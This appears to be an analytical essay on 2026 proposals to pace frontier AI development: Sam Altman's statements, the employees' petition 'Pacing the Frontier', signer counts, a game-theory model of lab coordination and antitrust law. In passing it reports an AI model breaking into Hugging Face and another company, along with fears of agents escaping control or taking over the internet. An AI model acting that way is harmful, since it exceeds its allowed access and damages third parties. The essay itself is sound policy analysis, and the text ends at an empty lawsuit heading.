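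Altman's position on government approval of new models had barely changed since June. Politico reported that he would not commit to mandatory vetting of frontier models, though he thought it important for the federal government to be able to test models with new levels of capability. He was willing to discuss the timing of a release with officials. When reporters asked whether and when OpenAI would release its next model, he answered, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about."

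Axios reported on 2 August that Altman had talked with the White House about building tools for pacing that the government could choose to use later. He wanted the tools and the decisions "in the hands of government, not any one company", so that democratic processes would control them. This is the clearest statement of a mechanism in the coverage, and it contradicts the idea of a voluntary slowdown. However, Axios introduced it with "We're told" and didn't name its source, who could have been someone at OpenAI who wanted the company to look responsible just after its models had hacked two other companies.

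There are still good reasons to believe the report. It is consistent with OpenAI's endorsement of the petition and with the plan Altman and Pachocki published in June, in which an international organization could slow frontier development when necessary. It also fits both of Altman's conditions from the podcast, since a decision by an elected government would look less like collusion than one by the labs.

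The proposal is also compatible with Altman's opposition to mandatory approvals. As Axios describes it, companies would keep releasing models without waiting for clearance, but the government could slow development in an emergency. The weakness is that the government would need legal authority to do so. Unless Congress gives an agency the power to stop a training run, the government would have to ask companies to cooperate, even if it had excellent tools for measuring and verifying a slowdown. Altman doesn't appear to have said which law should provide that power. Two members of Congress had just introduced one candidate, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government intervene when advanced AI escapes human control.

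### His fear of concentrated power

Altman's other main concern was that people would use safety as a reason to keep AI for themselves. According to Сизов, he accepted that much of the talk about safety had a real basis, but thought a good deal of it came from people who wanted, perhaps partly without realizing it, to concentrate power. He feared a world in which a small group tells everyone else that AI is too dangerous for them, and that only the group understands it and will make the right decisions for them. Сизов took this as a dig at Amodei.

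Altman returned to the theme in August. SiliconANGLE reported him as saying that some people were so struck by the size of the risks that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future". It interpreted his remarks as a reference to Amodei.

This fear explains his position fairly well. Three or four labs setting the pace of AI development would be the small group he described. The same worry applies to a government agency that decides which companies may have the best models, which may be part of why he resisted mandatory approvals but accepted a brake that would slow every company. The fear also explains why he would insist on democratic processes.

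If society is to harden, people outside the labs need access to strong models as well as time. The breach gave Altman an example, because Hugging Face had needed a capable model to defend itself and an American company's guardrails had hindered it. When Fortune asked whether it was concerning that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't answer directly, but he said that "putting these tools in defenders' hands is very important". Some of OpenAI's critics in Congress saw the same problem. In a letter to Altman on 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that attackers can overcome such guardrails, which can also prevent defenders from using the models.

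Wide access to AI is in tension with pacing its development. In July, OpenAI joined other companies in signing a letter supporting open-weight AI while it continued to sell closed models, and Axios described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the argument. By that month, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly matched the frontier. A government can slow the companies under its control, but it can't stop people elsewhere from improving a model like that. Altman could reply that only the few most capable models need pacing and that older ones can spread freely. He would then have to say how large the gap between them should be, which the July statements don't address.

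Altman's argument about motives also applies to OpenAI. Sizov noted that Dean W. Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, had said that Kimi K3 threatened the economics of the frontier labs. OpenAI would benefit commercially from some restrictions on open models and from avoiding other restrictions on its own models. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which faced questions from Congress about possible negligence, to discuss the breach as a sign of how fast the whole field was moving. These interests don't make Altman's fear unreasonable, but they do mean that his suspicion of other people's safety arguments can't settle who should control the pace.

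### The petition he did not sign

AFP reported that Altman did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* but gave no reason, and he doesn't seem to have offered one publicly. Although the petition came from employees, Amodei, who is also a chief executive, signed it, and so did OpenAI's head of research.

Axios first reported that Altman had said on Capitol Hill that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. In a later article, Axios wrote that OpenAI's researchers had helped. The first version suggests that the company was involved in writing the text, while the second could mean that a few employees worked on it because they believed in it. Either way, Altman chose to mention the connection to reporters when he could have called the petition a private matter for his staff.

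Altman may have left the petition unsigned because he thought the company's endorsement was enough, wanted to avoid signing beside a rival whose motives he distrusted, or preferred to keep his freedom to negotiate with the White House. No public evidence supports one of these explanations over the others, so we can infer little from his missing signature about which mechanism he preferred. If he had objected to a role for government, it would be strange for his company to endorse a petition asking for one, and even more so for him to advertise the company's help in writing it.

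### Company-led, government-led or undecided

The evidence that Altman proposed a company-led slowdown comes almost entirely from reporters' wording: AFP's "voluntarily", the idea that the industry would pace itself, and Сизов's unsupported sentence about evaluators. Altman's own conditions count against an agreement among the labs, and in Washington he discussed pacing with officials who could regulate his company.

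The podcast alone suggests that Altman was undecided. Including evidence from the following days, the best reading is that he wanted the US government to have the option to slow AI development, and probably to coordinate with other countries if it did so. This reading is uncertain mainly because the Axios report relies on anonymous sourcing. Without that report, the evidence would show that he wanted the government involved, but not that he wanted it to decide.

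Even if Altman's proposal is read as a call for a government-led slowdown, he asked for much less than a government-mandated one. He supported no bill that would impose a slowdown, named no event that should start one, and still declined to endorse mandatory vetting. He also did not promise that OpenAI would go slower in the meantime, apart from the pause after the breach.

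## What the employees' petition asked the US government to do

The roughly 160-word text of *Pacing the Frontier* contains one request. The signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask the government to slow anything down yet. Several reporters and at least one member of Congress interpreted the request as going further.

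### The argument for having an option

The signers start from the claim that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The claim is cautious and hard to dispute, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both written something similar in June. Some signers gave more direct testimony in comments published beside the text. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic. He wrote that the models did more of the work each month, including designing experiments and analyzing the results, and that this had significantly sped up progress. His colleague Alex Cloud had been writing code with Claude's help a year earlier, but by July he only gave Claude high-level instructions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, adds that OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut its own serving costs by 20%.

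The signers admit that nobody can say exactly how much automation will speed up AI development, but they see "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They give no probability or date. In the comments, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, plausible within two years. An anonymous Anthropic employee said the debate inside the companies was about whether AI would advance itself past human control in two years or four.

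For this reason, the signers write, industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Because an option need not be used, people who disagreed about slowing down could sign the same text. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave the fullest defense of this approach. She called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. But she thought it was too difficult to design during a crisis, so people should research and test it beforehand. Whether to use it would be a separate decision that required much stronger evidence and broad international agreement.

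However, a government that has the tools to slow an industry can use them too early or for its own purposes. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis would concentrate control more than one that people had time to design. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful".

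The signers then name two obstacles. The first is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The signers are saying only that nobody wants to slow down alone, and they extend the point to national laws by including countries. The second is that the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't exist. Even if all companies and governments wanted to slow down, they would have no agreed way to do it or to check on each other.

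### The wording of the request

The word "support" commits the government to very little. It could mean money, staff, diplomacy or a favorable speech, and it leaves open whether the United States would lead an effort or join one. When OpenAI endorsed the petition, it went further on this point and wrote of "work led by the U.S. government".

The petition doesn't name the countries that the "international effort" should include. The most important question is whether China would take part, and the signers have different views on this. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American labs was feasible and perhaps straightforward, and considered an arms race with China the much larger danger. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated that it wanted to collaborate on safety and that the United States should take up the offer. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States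 to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors kept advancing. All of them could sign because the petition doesn't cover what should happen if China refuses.

The signers give no examples of "technical and governance tools" either. Technical tools would presumably measure how fast AI research is moving and show whether a developer is keeping to a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, mentions an early result showing that a model's internal activity can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about the run. An inspector could then repeat part of a computation and check whether the numbers match. Governance tools would be the laws, agreements and institutions that determine who must slow down, and when. Song wanted any framework to rest on measurable risk rather than "arbitrary thresholds", but nobody has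 yet built a measure of risk that rival companies and governments would all accept.

The petition's most ambiguous phrase is "automated AI development". On a narrow reading, the signers want the ability to control only the extra speed that comes from AI systems doing research, so a company could still improve its models faster by hiring people or buying more chips. On a broad reading, they mean all development at the frontier. The previous sentence of the petition supports the broad reading because it mentions "frontier-wide progress". Anthropic seems to have read the phrase broadly, since its endorsement leaves out "automated" and refers to the frontier of AI development. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without being sure that automated research was the right thing to pace, or the only one.

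On either reading, the request covers work that companies do internally before any release. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote that rules covering only public models could "slow access without slowing the frontier", because developers might keep their most advanced systems private, where only a few people could use them and outsiders could not examine them.

The request begins with the phrase "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting particular models, and Mowshowitz thinks the signers added the phrase to present their idea to the White House as an extension of existing policy. This may have been good tactics, but monitoring releases is an odd foundation for pacing research that companies do before a release. A better starting point would be what Wolfe wanted in his comment, which was for companies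 to disclose more about how they train frontier models and use them internally, how fast they are progressing and what safeguards they have.

### What the signers left out

The signers did not ask for a slowdown in July 2026 or propose a trigger for a later one, such as a measured speed-up in research or a failed safety test. The petition contains no limit on computing power or model capabilities and does not name a body to enforce one. It sets no deadline for the government to produce the tools. It does not commit the signers' employers to anything, though two of those companies endorsed it separately. The March 2023 pause letter did include a limit, a duration and a fallback.

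A government could therefore grant the request without changing much. It could fund some research on verification, send officials to a conference and truthfully say that it had supported an international effort. By the signers' own reasoning, the most serious omission is the lack of a deadline. If automated research is close, tools that arrive in five years could be useless, but the petition gives the signers no basis for saying the government is late.

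Mowshowitz reports a related criticism from Tim Fist that the signers neither specify the interventions nor provide the kind of evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz agreed that both were missing but thought including them would have been a serious mistake. Nolan suggests that the petition's careful and slightly vague language may reflect how unsettled US policy was at the time.

Some signers noticed the vagueness too. Lauren Deason of Meta, without endorsing a slowdown, wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing the frontier means, and supported international cooperation to define it. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He signed because, if governments were going to attempt it anyway, he preferred a researched method to a sudden reaction to a crisis.

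### How reporters and politicians overstated it

ABC7 San Francisco and CBS News reported a call for a slowdown, while some other reports used the word "regulation", which isn't in the petition. The word is in the headline of Washenko (2026), *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, and Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* describes the signers as "calling for regulation" to pace the frontier and buy time. The petition describes buying time as an option society may need, but Semafor describes it as the purpose of rules the signers want now.

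It is a mistake to describe the petition as a call for regulation, but a more understandable one than calling it a request for a slowdown, because tools strong enough to pace an entire industry would probably include binding rules. One signer, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, did ask for immediate "binding regulatory oversight" of frontier AI because she thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments by the industry. But she was speaking for herself, and other signers wanted much less. Achiam hoped that the governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

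Members of Congress linked the petition to their own proposals. In *STATEMENT*, New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) announced on 4 August that he supported it, after first calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI". The signers had not asked for such rules, though he may be right that the country needs them. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, Representative Ted Lieu connected the petition to a proposed AI kill-switch bill.

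### Who signed

The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July, and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day. Willison gave the number as 1,324 on 2 August. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the petition, according to The Decoder.

A copy of the list from the first day shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, almost a quarter of the total. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that all 1,134 had passed an identity check, so the anonymous signers were presumably withholding their names from the public or their employers, not from the organizers. At least one of the named signers appears under a pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon signed with his real name, but the organizers listed him as "Roon" because they thought it was cooler.

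The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from that day also lists the signers' employers:

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of all signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Nearly half of the signers worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed and whose published position already went further than the petition. The 330 signatures from OpenAI and the 191 from Google are more informative, because those employees were not simply following their chief executive. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was missing from the list. Four American companies account for more than 98% of the signatures, so the list provides almost no evidence of what developers in China would accept.

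The signers include many of the people who direct research at these companies:

- From Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and his fellow co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah.
- From OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain.
- From Google, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment.
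- From Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and director of alignment and risk Summer Yue, as well as Song.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines headed the list of signatories. Willison also names Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Zhao's signature was awkward for his employer, Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg publicly attacked rival labs that same day for their talk of doom.

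Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff (546 of 5,567), 3.3% of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% of Google's (199 of 10,219) had signed the petition by the evening of 28 July. Mowshowitz reproduces these figures, which come to about 4% for the three companies together.

These percentages are rough. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where some employees have no profile and some former employees haven't updated theirs. The Google figure is the least reliable. The staff number used for it is far too small to be all of Google, and Mowshowitz reads it as the size of Google DeepMind, but the signers include people from hardware, cloud sales and other parts of Google. Trask counted signatures by searching the petition's web page for each company's name, which may have double-counted some people who left comments.

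Even accurate percentages would be hard to interpret. The denominators include recruiters, salespeople and others who don't build models, and most employees had had only a few hours to sign. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or worried about their job. The figures still show the signers were a small minority of the staff, although, as Mowshowitz points out, much more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

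### Why they turned to the government

Only 70 of the 1,134 first-day signers left a public comment. They probably had the strongest views, so their reasons may not be typical. The most common reason they gave for signing was that nobody can slow down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people time they badly needed, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

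Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, was unimpressed by the petition. "It is their company," he wrote. "They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs a company and could order it to slow down. It is a weaker challenge to the other signers, most of whom don't set their employer's pace and could do no more than resign. It also doesn't answer Gao, who argued that no company would stop, because its rivals would continue.

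Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown, which is one reason to involve the government rather than rely on companies to agree among themselves. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, called the petition the first of its kind to seem reasonable, because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own.

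Wolfe agreed with OpenAI's stated view that decisions about the pace of AI should come from democratic processes rather than individual labs. That would be a reason to involve the government even if the companies were free to make a deal. The public can't make such decisions without information, so he wanted disclosure by American companies first, then verifiable international coordination. No other signer's comment comes as close to laying out a sequence of steps. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic also wanted the elected US government to administer coordination between the labs.

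Dean Ball of OpenAI did not claim to know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI development. He wanted the government to make a plan for how to do it, and wrote that "failing to do so would be negligent". On this view, the government needs to prepare for a slowdown as it does for an epidemic, and a person can support the preparation while thinking the emergency unlikely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic took a similar view. He didn't think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet, but thought it might be in a couple of years.

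Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Grace Atwood of Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that slowing down did not mean reducing the pace of research at all, and that the industry should redirect more of its effort to safety. The 1,324 signatures therefore can't all be counted as support for slowing AI research.

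Schulman had a different hope for the petition. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Researchers at Google and OpenAI may each privately want to slow down but assume that those at the other company don't. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that coordination would become possible once people at the various labs, in both the United States and China, could see that the others agreed with them. The petition could establish this common knowledge among American researchers even if the government ignored it, but it did little to show what people in China thought.

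Schulman also wrote that he would "like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government got involved. The word "voluntarily", which AFP attached to Altman, therefore appears in the comments on the petition. Schulman wrote "also" and had signed a request for government support, although The Decoder presents his comment as a preference for the labs over the government. A company could start the design work without slowing down, and the government could still take over the result and make it binding.

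One reader who replied to Mowshowitz doubted that the signers had chosen the right audience. The reader argued that employees can influence their managers, as when OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back after the board removed him, but have much less influence over a government that doesn't want to give international bodies a say in military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public letters are very useful with them, because officials who don't know what is important can cite the letters to justify acting. Both could be right. The administration had argued that international rules would hold the United States back against China, as The Next Web notes, but it had also begun to intervene in the release of particular models.

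### The companies' endorsements

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition on their official accounts within hours. OpenAI wrote that AI might someday accelerate frontier development so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools for doing so with the US government, other labs and "the open-source community". The petition doesn't mention open-source developers, though any workable system would have to deal with them.

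In endorsing the petition, Anthropic emphasized that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, and connected the petition to its June research on recursive self-improvement. In a comment to CNN carried by ABC7 San Francisco, the company said the tools should include "the ability to slow it". The petition used "slow" only to describe why nobody wants to slow down alone, so Anthropic's comment made explicit the slowing that "pace" implies.

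Neither company promised to change its own plans. OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", which commits it to even less than the petition, whose signers stress that automated research could be close. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had asked the major labs in June to consider a coordinated pause. Endorsing the petition required much less of the companies than such a pause would have. Meta declined to comment on the petition, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

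### Did mild wording help?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticized the text clause by clause in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft about the danger, starting with the opening sentence, which says a better future is "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might offer.

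He also objected to "To realize AI's potential", because it assumes that AI is basically good and needs some extra care. "Address emerging risks" struck him as deliberately ambiguous, because a reader might think of models that escape a test environment and hack another company, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. He thought that security measures and oversight would help little once recursive self-improvement was properly under way. He would have replaced the whole clause with a statement that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

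Soares approved of parts of the petition. He called its passage on automated research solid, and he was glad that so many employees had admitted that society might need to buy time. He was also thankful for the work of getting people to agree on a text.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and strongly preferred Soares's replacement for the "buy time" clause, but he thought "stop" would have lost many signatures. He considered the petition close to the best available trade-off between saying more and getting more signatures, including those of important people. It separated preparing for an intervention from carrying one out, used "pace" rather than "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out the worst outcomes, so people who doubted that AI could kill everyone could sign alongside people who feared that it could. He accepted that the text was as ambiguous as possible about the risks and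 thought this was right. He also defended mentioning security and oversight, because these help a little and the signers hadn't claimed they were enough.

The comments support his prediction about signatures. Sawyer, Hadfield and Moore would probably not have signed a demand to stop, and Achiam might not have either. OpenAI might have found it harder to endorse one while it was building an automated researcher. The signatures are good evidence that many people at the leading labs take rapid automation seriously and want the government to prepare for it. But because the wording is mild, they don't show how many of those people share Soares's fears, or would support a particular limit that slowed their own employer.

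### Altman's position and the petition compared

AFP's French-language report on Altman, which Boursorama published as *Incident OpenAI* (2026), used "ralentissement volontaire" (voluntary slowdown) in its headline. But neither Altman's remarks nor the petition was complete enough to be a plan.

The petition and Altman differed in emphasis. The petition's text doesn't include Altman's conditions about regulatory capture and collusion, though Krisciunas raised regulatory capture in his comment. The petition is explicitly international, whereas Altman's proposal for an international body dates from June. Bold type in the table marks what neither the petition nor Altman specified.

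| Question | Altman in July 2026 | The petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts? | "We", which AFP took to mean the companies; he also discussed it with the White House | The US government, by supporting an international effort |
| Who decides whether to slow down? | Government and not any one company, according to an unnamed source in Axios | Not stated |
| Who is bound? | **Not stated by either** | **Not stated by either**; "frontier-wide" suggests all leading developers |
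| When does it begin? | **No date or trigger from either**; "as the models get more capable" | **No date or trigger from either**; the tools should exist before anyone needs them |
| What is slowed? | "The rate of AI development" | "The frontier of automated AI development" |
| How is it checked? | **Not stated by either** | **Not stated by either**; the tools it requests would presumably include some for checking |

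## Whether AI companies could slow down together without the government

AI companies don't need a new law to test each other's models, admit outside inspectors or hold back their own releases. An agreement among them to develop AI more slowly would be much harder to keep, because each company could gain by breaking it and the others might not notice in time. Some capable developers would also stay out of the agreement, and it could be illegal in the United States.

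### The case for leaving it to the companies

Companies could start slowing down immediately. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation institute METR that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if Congress took a year to pass a law, AI systems would by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long. By contrast, within a week of disclosing that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused work on that model.

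The companies also know more than any regulator about what they are building. Their researchers can see which capabilities are improving fastest and which experiments they could postpone. Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that because governments are so distant from the labs, an important means of improving safety may lie inside the labs.

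If a safety test turns out to measure the wrong thing, companies can replace it within weeks, while Congress might take years to amend a law. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) feared that even a law written to help the companies cooperate could become obsolete as the technology changed.

The leading companies already cooperate a little. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors training on their models' outputs. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Unlike a slowdown, neither project required any company to give up a lead.

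### A worked example with two companies

Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented.

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

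A penalty for racing would change the companies' incentives. If the expected penalty is more than 1, a company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a one-in-four chance, the fine must be above 4, which is more than a company earns by racing while its rival slows down. If inspectors could catch every violation, a fine just above 1 would be enough. But companies can fine each other only under a contract, and a court would probably refuse to enforce a contract that broke antitrust law.

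Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them another way to punish cheating. Suppose each slows down for as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. If A breaks the agreement, it gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later period, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let *w* be the value A places now on a payoff of 1 in the next period. The later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today, which is at least 1 whenever *w* is at least one third. So the companies can sustain restraint without a fine if both value the next period's payoffs at least a third as much as current ones. A company that plans years ahead should easily meet this condition.

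The condition is harder to meet if cheating takes time to discover. If A can race for *k* periods before B notices, A collects the extra 1 in each of them, and the condition becomes *w*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/3. With four such periods, *w* must be at least about 0.76.

The bigger problem is that the first company to automate AI research might gain a lasting lead. Suppose a company that races alone for one period then gets 4 in every later period and its rival gets 0, whatever the rival does. The company now gets 4 in every period if it races and 3 if both hold back, so patience no longer helps. A good chance of such a lead is enough to break the agreement. If racing alone for one period gives A a two-thirds chance of staying ahead for good, and both companies race otherwise, A can expect an average of 3 in each later period. It would have got the same by keeping its promise, but it also gets an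 extra 1 in the period when it races alone.

The threat to race later therefore stops working when one company thinks it is about to automate research, which is also when most supporters of pacing would want a slowdown.

The example leaves out the danger to the company that races. If A expects accidents to reduce its payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, it will prefer to slow down as long as B does. It will still race if B races, since 1 is better than 0. In that case the companies need reassurance about each other more than they need fines. Amodei gave a reason to think the danger was large. He feared that within 6–12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But most of that damage would fall on other people. Felstead points out that each lab may also consider itself more careful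 than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

### What companies can observe of each other

A company can judge a rival's latest public model fairly well by testing the rival's released models, reading its safety reports and hiring its former employees. But it has no reliable way to see what the rival is training now, or how much of the rival's research is done by AI systems. Outsiders learned whose model had attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI told them. Likewise, the figures on how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes come from Anthropic.

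The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had the same limitation, since it covered only public models. Access to unreleased models would reveal more, but it could also let a competitor work out release dates or product plans. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse such access, and Felstead warns that exchanging these details can raise antitrust concerns.

Amodei proposes that each company give a team from an outside organization, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic has committed to it on its own. The evaluators could warn one company that another had begun to race, without revealing the other's secrets. The arrangement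 would work only between companies that accept it, so Amodei also wants governments to require it of the others.

He compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is clearly right in a single round of the example, since catching every violation achieves nothing if the fine is zero. Detection is more useful when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because B can respond by racing again. But that threat doesn't deter a company that expects a lasting lead, so Karpf's objection holds for automated research.

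### Rivals outside the agreement

In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down in coordination with other labs, but that some of them might not agree, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Free Press Journal in *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. The American labs most likely to refuse were xAI and Meta.

Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was missing from the July petition and from Felstead's 2025 list of Frontier Model Forum members. But when Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, Musk publicly agreed the same day, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Musk's response suggests that xAI might join an agreement, though it doesn't commit the company to one. Meta belongs to the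 Forum, but Zuckerberg's attacks on the other labs' warnings make it a less likely partner.

A company that refuses to join an agreement does little harm if it is far behind, but one close to the frontier makes slowing down less rewarding for everyone else. If competition from Meta meant that A and B each got less than 1 by slowing down, instead of 3, they would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely. They also have few ways to force Meta to join. Jointly refusing to do business with it would be a boycott, which raises antitrust problems of its own. A US law could bind Meta whether it agreed or not.

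Neither an agreement among American companies nor an American law can bind Chinese developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which was already close to the frontier in July. However the American companies spread out a slowdown, they can delay the frontier only by the length of their lead before someone overtakes them. Suppose they are six months ahead of every outsider. If they stop completely, the outsiders catch up after six months, and the frontier has been delayed by six months. If they continue at half speed, the outsiders catch up after a year, but by then the companies have made six months' worth of progress, so the delay is still six months.

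Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two and writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. If Chinese models are only months behind, he can't have both unless Chinese developers slow down too. Some might, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from, and the American companies' joint work against copying could slow them further. The American companies' unreleased models may also be further ahead of Chinese ones than their public models are. The lead could therefore last longer than a few months, but it would be optimistic to count on two years.

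### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

Altman said in July that pacing must not feel like "collusion", and US law gives companies good reason to worry about this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It therefore applies only to agreements, so a company that decides entirely by itself to stop training a model doesn't violate it, however much its customers lose.

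Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification, because they are so likely to be harmful. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. An agreement to pause looks like a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

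A court could still consider the companies' reasons. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because sports leagues can't exist unless competitors agree on some restrictions. AI companies can't easily use this argument, since they already make their products without such an agreement. They might do better with another exception that Felstead describes, for arrangements that judges have little experience with.

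Even then, a safety justification might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favor of competition, so the engineers could not defend their ban on the grounds that competition was too dangerous for their industry. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies.

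The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection disagree about how antitrust law treats cooperation on safety. One thinks the ordinary rule of reason can handle legitimate safety cooperation. Another thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents judges from weighing safety against harm to competition, and fears that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for many other social goals. A company's lawyers therefore could not confidently tell it that a joint slowdown was legal.

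The risk also depends on the design. Felstead analyzes four versions of the *Coordinated Pausing* proposal from 2023:

| Design | Legal risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each company decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails its tests | High, because they agree to limit output |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when any company's model fails | Uncertain; independent tests help, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
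| A law requires companies to pause | None under antitrust law, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for leaving as the features that would make a contract effective. These would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that the companies had an agreement. In the two-company example, both companies would do better by racing if each expected slowing down together to cost it more than 2 in damages and legal fees.

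### The lawsuit over the September statements

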